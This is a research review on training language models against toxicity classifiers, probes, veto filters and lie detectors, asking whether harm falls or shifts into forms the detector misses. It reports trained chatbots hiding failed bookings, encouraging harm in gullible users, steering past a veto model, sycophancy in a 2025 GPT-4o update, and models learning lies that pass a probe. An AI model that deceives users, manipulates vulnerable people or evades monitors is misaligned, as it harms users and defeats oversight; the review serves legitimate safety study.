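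If the drop in AUC is real, the model may still be producing toxic text while its activations show this less plainly. The AUC could also have fallen because the model improved, with training removing the most blatant responses and leaving a few mild ones. A slur is easy for a probe to separate from a polite reply, but two responses that the classifier scored 0.55 and 0.45 are hard to separate, even though the first counts as toxic and the second does not.

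A third explanation is possible because the AUC is calculated from the classifier's labels. If the classifier passes a toxic response and a probe gives it a high score, the AUC counts this against the probe, so displacement could lower the AUC of a probe that is working correctly. People could distinguish these explanations by reading the responses, particularly those that the classifier passed, but the study includes no human ratings.

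The training also gave the model little opportunity to find the classifier's weak points. The original model wrote all the responses before training began, and the classifier compared only five at a time. A process that keeps revising text has more opportunity to find them. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that iterated rewriting can greatly lower detection by moderation systems. A good result from one round of DPO is therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a platform that trains against its classifier continuously.

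### Why the probes may have survived

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes rewards the model for keeping the features the probes use, since it has to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones by those features. They argue that a text classifier creates no such incentive. The method gives some reason to doubt this hypothesis. Whichever detector chose the texts, the DPO loss contains only the two texts and their probabilities, so the model receives no probe scores. Any difference must come from which texts the detectors select. Probes may select pairs whose activations already differ clearly, and training on those pairs would strengthen that difference, but the experiment does not test this.

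In another experiment, the probe was part of the loss itself. Wehner and Fritz used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict given texts, on 10,000 samples from Civil Comments. They minimised

L = L_text + λp,

where L_text is the usual prediction loss, p is the toxicity probability from the probe, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A developer might do this to learn from unfiltered social media posts without picking up their tone.

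The penalty reduced toxicity only slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 0.22 to 0.38, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 0.35, with either one probe or ten. In a separate trial that rotated through ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 lowered the rate from 0.37 to 0.34.

The probes used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, with an AUC of 0.942 for the single probe compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so the activations still contained information about toxicity. Wehner and Fritz think the model lowered the probe's scores for all responses while keeping toxic ones above non-toxic ones. If so, a developer who kept the old threshold would see fewer flags. They also think this method makes evasion easier because the training signal passes directly through the probe.

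*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that GPT-2 produced less toxic text after DPO even though its parameters had barely changed. The components that promote toxic words were still there, and activating them could still elicit toxic text. The paper attributed the improvement mainly to lower activity in these components. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested that claim by setting the toxic components of several models to their post-DPO activity without making DPO's other changes. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect came from elsewhere. In both accounts, a model can produce less toxic text without losing the ability to produce it.

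### What human raters found in 2021

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) provides the best early evidence that detoxification reduces toxicity. The DeepMind team tested three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The first removed documents from the training data if Perspective API scored them as toxic; the strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The second generated up to four outputs and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. The third used a classifier to steer the model's internal states during generation.

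Given a toxic prompt, the original model had an 87% chance of producing at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective API scored above 0.5. Combining the methods cut this to 8%. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations from every version of the model. Their toxicity ratings fell too, and were generally lower for versions with lower automatic scores. The methods therefore did reduce toxicity, at least of the kind the raters were instructed to look for, which did not include subtler harms such as stereotypes visible only across many texts.

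High Perspective API scores became less reliable as detoxification became stronger. Among continuations scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest interventions most were false positives. In the most strictly filtered model's output, 30.2% of the continuations with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The classifier was overstating the remaining toxicity rather than missing it, so this is a Goodhart effect but not displacement. A developer who kept lowering the score at this point would mostly be removing harmless text. The ratings are weaker evidence about missed harm, because Welbl and colleagues deliberately gave their raters extra high-scoring continuations, which would have been rare in a random sample. They reweighted the ratings to correct the averages, but the raters still read fewer low-scoring texts, where any missed harm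 would be, than they would have in a random sample of the same size.

### The cost to minority dialects

False positives affect some groups more than others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "Muslim".

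Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English and on White-aligned English. Perplexity was already about three times higher on African-American English before any intervention, and it was almost 400 times higher at the strongest setting of one method. Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 prompts, half in each dialect, and found that all four detoxification methods reduced toxicity but usually made the text worse in quality. The loss of quality was greater when the prompt was in African-American English, because the detoxified models tended to change the subject in response to those prompts.

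Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled data. Annotators who do not know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words for these groups appear unusually often in toxic examples. A classifier learns both associations, and training against it passes them on to the language model. The flagged rate can then fall because the model avoids a dialect or a group's name, even if it writes as much abuse as before.

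Welbl and colleagues found a similar drawback and also showed how a classifier can measure it wrongly. After strict filtering of the training data, their model had a 22% chance of producing at least one continuation with a high toxicity score in 25 samples when the prompt was in African-American English, compared with 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap, rating 2% of the continuations toxic for African-American English and 4% for White-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error.

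Wehner and Fritz did not test for this side effect. They measured perplexity on toxic comments and on Wikipedia articles, and found that DPO changed perplexity on the articles very little. A model could show the same result and still become much worse at a dialect that rarely appears in Wikipedia.

### Checks in newer studies

Human ratings remain rare in newer work, and the studies that include them are small. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced toxicity by adjusting a few of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Two annotators rated 60 outputs from Llama-3-8B under each condition, without knowing which method had produced each text. Their average toxicity rating fell by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.184. Scores from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, fell by about 26% averaged over the same three datasets.

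This agreement suggests that the reduction was real, but a fall from 0.240 to 0.184 is equivalent to only about three fewer toxic outputs in 60. Wang and colleagues also chose the attention heads using labelled pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, not Detoxify's scores, so the classifier was a held-out measure. Its agreement with the human raters therefore does not show that it would stay accurate if a developer trained a model against it.

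*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates which words in the training data make a model more toxic and penalises the model for learning them. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in a model without any such intervention, with improvements on both implicit and explicit toxicity. But it uses Detoxify both to select the toxic examples that guide the method and to score the finished models on its main benchmark. Wehner and Fritz also used a classifier from the Detoxify project, so results from these studies could agree partly because their classifiers make similar errors.

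Changing the test prompts can also expose a weakness. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DExperts, which steers a model's choice of words as it writes. By an automatic score, none of its outputs were toxic on a benchmark of mostly explicit toxicity, but 1.5% were on ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate speech without obvious slurs. The paper describes 98.5% as a high safety rate, but the 1.5% excludes any implicit hate that the score missed.

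### Output too broken to be toxic

A toxicity score can also fall because the model has stopped writing meaningful text. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this pseudo-detoxification in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They studied methods that change a model's parameters to suppress its unsafe answers to particular prompts. On 50 test prompts, one method removed nearly all unsafe responses from several models. But Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost only repeated words, which the safety classifier labelled safe. Only Qwen2-7B still wrote normal, non-toxic responses.

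Stronger editing generally reduced unsafe responses but increased repetition, so Dong and colleagues added a detector for extreme repetition and counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures.

Other detoxification methods show milder versions of this problem. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that a detoxified GPT2-XL gave shorter, sometimes empty responses to toxic prompts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the strongest setting for Llama-3-8B cut the toxicity score to 0.01 but more than doubled perplexity compared with the untouched model and lowered the fluency rating from 1.47 to 0.45 on a three-point scale.

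Broken output removes harmful content rather than displacing it, but it removes harmless content too, so the reduction is not useful. An engagement optimiser would probably discourage broken output, as it discourages refusals. Developers who test a classifier penalty without an engagement reward could therefore see a fall in toxicity that would not last once they added one.

### SafeTune and the benefit of repetition

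d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, found that encouraging repetition helped to make responses less harmful. Their method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and searches for better generation settings, such as how random the choice of words is and how strongly the system discourages repetition. It also chooses among three short safety instructions. For each combination, the model writes five responses to a harmful request. A classifier determines the share that are harmful, while another model measures how closely the responses match the request. The search keeps the combinations with the best trade-offs between low harm and high relevance, and varies them over 15 generations of 20 candidates.

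On Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, the selected settings produced significantly less harmful and more relevant responses than the defaults. But nobody checked the harm score independently. D'Aloisio and colleagues reported the same classifier score that the search had minimised, for the same prompt used in the search.

Selection can make such a result look better than it is, even if the classifier never errs. Suppose a combination of settings produces harmful responses 30% of the time. The chance that five responses are all harmless is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a search through some 300 candidates would find many perfect scores by luck. The default settings were not chosen for their score, so they did not get this advantage. Scoring new responses from the winning settings would remove it.

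The settings that did best all had a repetition penalty below one, which encourages the model to reuse words. d'Aloisio and colleagues do not establish why this helped, but their definition of harm may explain it. They count a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful, so the classifier may pass repetitive text because it gives less usable information. Repeating words from the request could also raise the relevance score, which measures similarity to the request. Both scores could then improve while the answers became worse.

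The paper's printed example suggests the opposite. The optimised model refuses a request for help with stealing passwords and offers constructive alternatives, while the original model refuses but then explains how to build a website. A single example cannot show how common such answers were. d'Aloisio and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary because it covers one model and two prompts and relies on automatic scores. They plan to examine the responses directly in future work.

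## What happens when a model is rewarded for user approval and filtered for harm?

When developers reward a chatbot for user approval and remove harmful conversations from its training data, harmful output often becomes less common, but it can persist in a form the filter does not detect. Williams and colleagues tested this combination in the chatbot experiment mentioned earlier. They used simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the engagement reward and a second language model as the moderation classifier. In this experiment, unlike the toxicity experiments above, harmful output could earn the model a higher reward.

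The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. They placed it in four settings:

- Therapy talk: the user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and approves of replies that support the behaviour.
- Booking help: the user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error.
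- Action advice: the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping essential medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- Political questions: the user has a known ideology and prefers replies that agree with it.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice.

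### How the iterated training works

In each round, the current model talks to simulated users. A feedback model then rates its replies from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. This was Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three of the settings and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in action advice. The score of a reply is the average rating weighted by the feedback model's probabilities,

r = Σ k · p(k), for k from 1 to 10,

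where p(k) is the probability it gives to rating k. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest scores count as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest count as thumbs-down.

The researchers then update the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but needs only single responses labelled good or bad rather than pairs. Because the labels are relative, some conversations always count as thumbs-up, even in a round where every user is fairly satisfied.

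Williams and colleagues trained the model until its average rating stopped rising, then evaluated the version with the highest rating, which a company would probably choose to release. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge how harmful or deceptive that version's conversations were. In action advice, they instead measured harm by the share of simulated users who took the harmful action.

### What the model learned without a filter

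Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In therapy conversations, the model encouraged substance abuse, theft and violence. In action advice, it left out the risks, and on political questions it agreed with even the most extreme views. In booking help, it learned three ways to hide booking errors: claiming that the booking had succeeded, casting doubt on whether the user should book at all, or carrying on as if nothing had happened. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

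Williams and colleagues assumed in these runs that every user would reward harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people value honest advice. They therefore mixed exploitable users with others who wanted the chatbot to discourage them. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

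Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. In one example, it responded to two nearly identical versions of a user who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The model offered to help the independent version with his anger, but told the gullible version that his staff and family were to blame.

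The model could tell exploitable users from the others even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each, it learned to distinguish them by their favourite colour. In another, the opening messages were the same for both groups, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation developed. In that experiment, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

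Random checks are much less useful when a model targets particular users. If 2% of users are exploitable and the model harms only them, a random sample of 200 conversations will contain about four harmful ones.

### Removing harmful conversations from the training data

The filter was a "veto model", again GPT-4o-mini, which judged each conversation before it could enter the training data. Williams and colleagues tested four variants:

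- Normal: a short, general prompt asks whether the chatbot's replies are harmful, and the filter discards the conversation if they are.
- Constitution: the prompt contains a long list of principles, including honesty and avoiding manipulation.
- Five-point: the veto model rates harm from 1 to 5, and the filter discards anything above 2. This is a strict threshold, since the untrained model's therapy replies already scored about 2.
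- Negative training: the filter uses the normal prompt, but vetoed conversations become examples of what the model should avoid.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no variant was clearly best and none solved the problem. Combining the five-point scale with negative training did not add their benefits together. The results differed more by setting:

| Setting | Behaviour after filtered training | Did the veto model recognise it? |
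|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Still encouraged harmful behaviour | Mostly |
| Political questions | Still agreed with harmful views | Mostly |
| Booking help | Stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from booking | Lies yes, steering often not |
| Action advice | Still nudged users towards harmful actions | Often not |

Booking help shows the change in form most clearly. In one example, a user wants a weekend pass for a film festival but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring. The original model mentions a technical problem and offers to try again. After training on approval alone, the model invents dates and a price for the pass. After training with the harm filter as well, it agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests watching a trailer before buying anything, but never mentions the technical problem.

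The veto model had the information it needed to catch this. It could see the failed tool call, and its prompt said that the user could not and gave hiding errors as an example of deception. Williams and colleagues had expected the veto model to fail in booking help only if they hid the tool call from it.

### How the model learned harm from harmless examples

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter worked as intended on individual conversations. Those it let through were much less harmful than the model's average output, but the model still learned extreme behaviour. Williams and colleagues report in their summary of the work that the share of therapy conversations the filter vetoed rose to almost 100% during training.

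Their explanation is that the model learned from the ratings to be more encouraging, and went further than any of the examples it was trained on. Suppose that replies range from 0, a firm warning, to 10, strong encouragement, and that the filter discards everything above 4. At first the replies range from 0 to 3, so all of them pass. Users give the 3s a thumbs-up and the 0s a thumbs-down, so the model becomes more encouraging. In the next round, replies range from 2 to 6. The filter removes the 5s and 6s, but among the rest the 4s still get better ratings than the 2s. The model therefore becomes still more encouraging, and nothing in the training data indicates that a 7 is worse than a 4.

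Negative training penalises the model for vetoed conversations instead of simply discarding them, so its failure to solve the problem is harder to explain. It may fail because the approval ratings still favour the most encouraging replies among those that pass the filter, which works against the penalty.

The harm remained, and the veto model could still recognise most of it, so this outcome is neither reduction nor displacement. A company that also ran the veto model on live conversations could have blocked most harmful replies in these two settings, although in therapy talk almost no replies would have been left to show the user. In booking help and action advice, the same safeguard would have let much of the harm through.

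### How far the booking result is evidence of displacement

The booking result fits the definition of displacement because flagged harm (the lies) fell and missed harm (the steering) took its place. But the model also learned to steer users away from booking when there was no filter, so the filter did not cause it to invent a new evasion. The filter mainly removed the lies, a competing behaviour that had earned approval.

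Williams and colleagues asked some trained models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, and the reasoning contained no obvious plan to deceive the filter. After filtered training, a model helping a user with a flight to Bali wrote that it would address the user's worry about monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations, and called this helpful. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but selecting for replies that please users and pass the filter is enough to explain the result.

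The simulated users are a more serious weakness. The feedback model for the booking task was told that the user does not like errors, so an honest reply was likely to get a low rating. The chatbot was told that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. Some error messages also told it not to suggest buying tickets after an error, so a model that steered the user away from buying was partly following instructions. Real users might well prefer to hear that the system is down, in which case rewarding approval would encourage honesty. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a filter does when honesty lowers approval, but it does not establish how often that happens.

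GPT-4o-mini was both the filter and the judge of the results, so the judge was not a fully held-out measure. It could count the steering because a separate prompt instructed it to check whether the chatbot was trying to talk the user out of booking. If training had also produced a kind of manipulation that none of the prompts described, the judge might have missed it. For milder problems such as overeating, it was also known not to count encouragement as harmful unless it was given the note that the user was gullible.

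In action advice, GPT-4o-mini also predicted whether the user would take the harmful action. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on whether a reply looks harmful. It still showed harm after filtering, so the veto model was missing replies that led users to act. It is less clear whether the trained model had shifted towards subtler replies or the veto model had never recognised this kind of nudging.

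It is also unclear whether total harm fell in booking help. A user who believes a false confirmation may turn up at a hotel that has no room, while a user who gives up on a film festival loses less. Judged by severity, the filter probably made the average conversation less harmful. But users eventually discover a false booking and can complain, whereas a user whom the chatbot talked out of a trip may never learn of the error. The remaining harm could therefore be harder to correct.

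The size and age of the models also limit the result. The experiment dates from 2024, and a stronger veto model might detect the steering, but a stronger chatbot might also learn subtler ways to gain approval. Williams and colleagues expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

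### Safety data improved the benchmark scores

Williams and colleagues also mixed safety training data into every round, using two public collections of human preferences about safe answers, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Even at 75% of the training data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

It did improve the model's scores on standard tests. Two of these measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. One checked how a user's stated opinion affected the accuracy of the model's answers, and the other how a user's attachment to a piece of work affected its feedback. The third was the Perspective API measure from the 2021 detoxification study, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. Williams and colleagues report these scores, where lower is better:

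| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A developer who relied on these scores would choose the model trained with safety data, because it looks safer than the original on all three tests. But that model still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy talk. The model trained with 2% exploitable users looks about the same as the original, probably because the test prompts contain no sign of an exploitable user. To detect the harm, the developer would have to test the model on conversations like those in its training.

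### When safety training limits the harm

A later study suggests that the starting model and the wording of the task strongly affect how much harm approval training produces. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three settings (therapy talk, action advice and political questions) and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users in each setting were exploitable. The training loop had no moderation filter, so the study measures how much harm a filter would have to catch.

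Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies (here, five) to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. This is on-policy reinforcement learning, so the model learns only from its own current output. Williams and colleagues also collected fresh conversations in every round, but they picked the best and worst from a large pool covering different prompts. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that picking this way lets a rare harmful reply enter the training more easily.

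If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is 80% across 160 conversations and about 5% across five replies to one prompt. But a full run in the newer study covers 600 prompts and 3,000 replies, so at the same rate it would still produce about 30 harmful ones.

To measure harm, GPT-4.1-mini, which played no part in the reward, rated each reply from 1 to 10. In therapy talk and action advice, this harmful exploitation score (HEX) is higher the more the reply encourages the harmful behaviour. On political questions, it is higher the more the reply matches the user's ideology. The main result is the gap

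HEX gap = HEX(exploitable users) − HEX(other users),

taken at its highest point during training. A large gap means that the model targets exploitable users. A model that encourages everyone equally has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not prove that the model is safe.

The three researchers also rated 150 replies without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement between the judge and the researchers was almost as high as agreement among the researchers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.786 compared with 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the judge rated the therapy and advice replies as less harmful than the researchers did, so its scores are better suited to comparing models than to judging how safe any one model is.

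The rank correlation between model size and gap was −0.84 in therapy talk, meaning larger models had smaller gaps, but +0.81 for action advice and +0.72 for political questions. The sample is small, with eleven models from a few families, but the difference between therapy talk and the other two settings is large.

Therapy talk and action advice pose similar problems, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step to find the cause of the reversal. They first told the model that it was a therapist, and after this change alone, larger models were no longer more harmful. They then added explicit notes about the user's vulnerability, and finally removed the difference in writing style between the two kinds of user. The result came close to that of therapy talk only after this last change. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but they are better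 at noticing and exploiting a user who is subtly asking for approval.

Size alone did not protect the models in therapy talk. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training had gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models, while chat models with about 7 billion parameters had little or no gap. This suggests that safety training made harmful replies so rare that GRPO seldom reinforced them. The protection was hard to predict from early behaviour. Three Qwen models began with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models in its family.

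These results make it harder to generalise from the earlier experiment. Williams and colleagues had used Llama-3-8B, which, among the Llama models in the newer study, earned the highest rewards and gave the most harmful replies in therapy talk. A different starting model or training method might have produced fewer harmful replies for their filter to catch. But in action advice, where their veto model often failed to recognise harm, the newer study found more exploitation in larger models, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

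### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached real users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

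ChatGPT's training rewarded more than user approval. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and safety among the qualities it considers when choosing reward signals, but it does not give their weights. The case therefore resembles the penalised reward described earlier. OpenAI could not attribute the change to the ratings alone, because the update also altered memory and how the model used recent information.

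Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and also included questions about suicide and health.
- Expert testers spent time with the model, and some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
- A small share of users tried the update in a comparison with the existing version, and they seemed to like it.

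None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The user comparison was also a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on it. OpenAI released the update based on these results despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

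OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes a filter that the sycophantic replies had evaded, so this is not a known case of displacement. It is closer to a case of an objective that leaves out an attribute, because the release checks did not measure the harm that approval training was encouraging.

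OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user comparisons looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when it used feedback. The tests could keep a sycophantic model from reaching users, but training would continue to produce such models unless the rewards changed.

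## What decides whether training against a detector produces compliance or evasion?

Williams and colleagues found that a filter sometimes reduced harm and sometimes left the model with a kind of harm that the filter missed. The outcome depends largely on whether becoming harmless is an easier way to pass than disguising harm, and on whether the model can learn during training which disguises pass. The theory of strategic classification explains the first factor, and two recent studies of lie detectors show the effect of the second.

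### The cost of changing to pass

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper models such gaming as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier f, and a Contestant, who sees it and may then alter their own features. A Contestant with features x changes them to whichever y maximises

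f(y) − c(x, y),

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant changes only if they can reach an accepted y for less than 2.

The Jury wants to classify Contestants correctly by the features they had before making any changes. In the simplest case, each set of features has a score, and the effort needed to move to a higher-scoring set is the difference between the two scores. The best rule is then a threshold on the score, set high enough to allow for gaming. If qualified Contestants start just above 5 and can each raise their score by up to 2, as can everyone else, the Jury should set the threshold at 7, which all qualified Contestants can reach and no unqualified ones can. But a qualified Contestant at 5.5 then has to raise their score by 1.5 to be accepted.

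Hardt and colleagues prove that, with less convenient cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar result for finding rules that are only locally optimal.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a link or phone number, because the message then no longer serves its purpose, but loses almost nothing by changing the number of words. A classifier built on these assumptions outperformed a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed losses were partly wrong. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond and did not observe how real spammers responded.

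For moderation, this suggests relying on features that an author can't remove from a harmful post without defeating its purpose. But in the model, every change counts as gaming, whether the author disguises the abuse in a post or rewrites the post to be civil, because the Jury judges both by the original post.

### When a rule rewards real effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) distinguishes the effort an evaluator wants from effort that only raises the score. In its main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Studying raises both the test and homework grades, while each shortcut raises only one.

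Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test grade and homework grade, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, the student does better by cheating. If the teacher counts both grades equally, studying adds 4 points in total and either shortcut adds 3, so the student studies, even though a shortcut is the fastest way to raise either grade alone.

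Now suppose that studying adds only 1 point to each grade. The student can get the same two points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left to raise the grades further. No weighting of the grades can make studying worthwhile. In general, the teacher can induce the student only to study if

s₁/g₁ + s₂/g₂ ≥ 1,

where s₁ and s₂ are what studying adds to the two grades and g₁ and g₂ are what the matching shortcuts add. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

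Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general version for any number of actions and measurements. If some rule that never penalises a higher measurement can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. An evaluator for whom no weighted sum works therefore needs different measurements rather than a more complicated formula.

A platform could apply this by scoring posts with several classifiers. Making a post less harmful should improve all the scores, while disguising the harm might improve only one. This works only if the classifiers have different weaknesses, and existing ones often share them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested Jev, a safety judge meant to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently judged 30 of them safe. Of those 30, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent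 of Jev's, it would have missed only about three.

The theorem also assumes that a higher score is always better, which is roughly the case when the reward includes a penalty. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies agents who only need to pass with reasonably high probability, which resembles facing a filter with a threshold.

### Why telling the two apart requires causal knowledge

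Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows which actions are worthwhile. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, ask what it takes to know this. In their example, a company prefers software engineers who have contributed to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if better engineers merely tend to contribute more. The same correlation between skill and contributions could appear in the company's data either way.

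They define the improvement that a classifier f causes as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before],

where Y is the quality that matters, here engineering skill. A positive value means improvement, and anything else counts as gaming.

Miller and colleagues' main theorem concerns a hypothetical procedure that, for any such problem, either finds a classifier that causes improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose we know which features are directly linked but not which influences the other. Running the procedure once for each link would reveal all the directions, provided that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. Ordinary data generally cannot settle those directions, so the procedure would need causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment. They stress that this does not make the task impossible.

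A classifier can also cause improvement while relying only on a feature that has no effect on Y, if changing that feature together with a cause of Y is easier than changing it alone. For example, if an angry author finds it easier to calm down than to stay angry without swearing, a classifier that only counts swear words could make posts less hostile.

### A classifier of wording and a classifier of meaning

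Training against a classifier that scores a post's surface wording could produce compliance on slurs but evasion on threats. A slur itself hurts the people it names, so an author who removes it has usually made the post less harmful. The harm of a threat depends mostly on what the target understands, so an author can reword it to pass the classifier and leave it just as frightening.

Labelled posts might not reveal this difference, because slurs and violent words are both common in harmful posts. A platform could learn more by testing versions of a post with and without the flagged words and measuring how each version affects readers.

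Classifiers learn from labelled examples and pick up correlations with wording as well as meaning, as they did with dialect and the names of minority groups in the detoxification studies. This leaves room for evasion, whereas a post could pass a perfect classifier of meaning only by communicating something less harmful. Real classifiers may be harder to satisfy through wording alone than simpler detectors are, but rewording can still work.

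Even a classifier that judges only wording gives an author a reason to write something milder if using coded language to get past it would lose too many readers to be worthwhile.

### Training a model with a lie detector

The theory covers what an optimiser gains from each response to a classifier, but not whether a language model in training will find the most rewarding one. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with lies. They invented about 65,000 conversations, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive if the background information directly contradicts it.

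The detector was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Cundy and Gleave trained on 5% of the conversations. They used it only to help label the rest. The set-up imitates a company with cheap labellers, who prefer a lie they do not notice, and expensive labellers, who check the answers that the detector flags. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labellers chose a lie worth r over the truth with probability

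e^r / (e^r + e^1),

which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The 2025 paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its own formula yields 12%.)

After a first round of training on the chosen answers, the researchers trained the model further with either DPO or GRPO. GPT-4o, which had no part in the rewards, then judged whether the model's answers to new questions were deceptive. Its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

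### The detector's true positive rate

Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it flags, by moving its threshold. When the rate was below about 70%, the model trained with GRPO lied in response to most questions, and its lies nearly always passed the detector used in training. The share of the model's answers that were lies was 93% with a detector that caught 57% of lies, and 8% with one that caught 95%.

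The rewards alone do not explain why lying was so common at rates as high as 0.7. If T is the true positive rate, a model that lied without regard to the detector would earn an average of

2(1 − T) − T = 2 − 3T,

which is less than the 1 it would earn for the truth whenever T is above one third. For lying to pay at higher rates, the model must have learned to tell the kind of lie that passes. The detector's average accuracy on the original lies was then a poor guide to its accuracy on the lies the model actually told.

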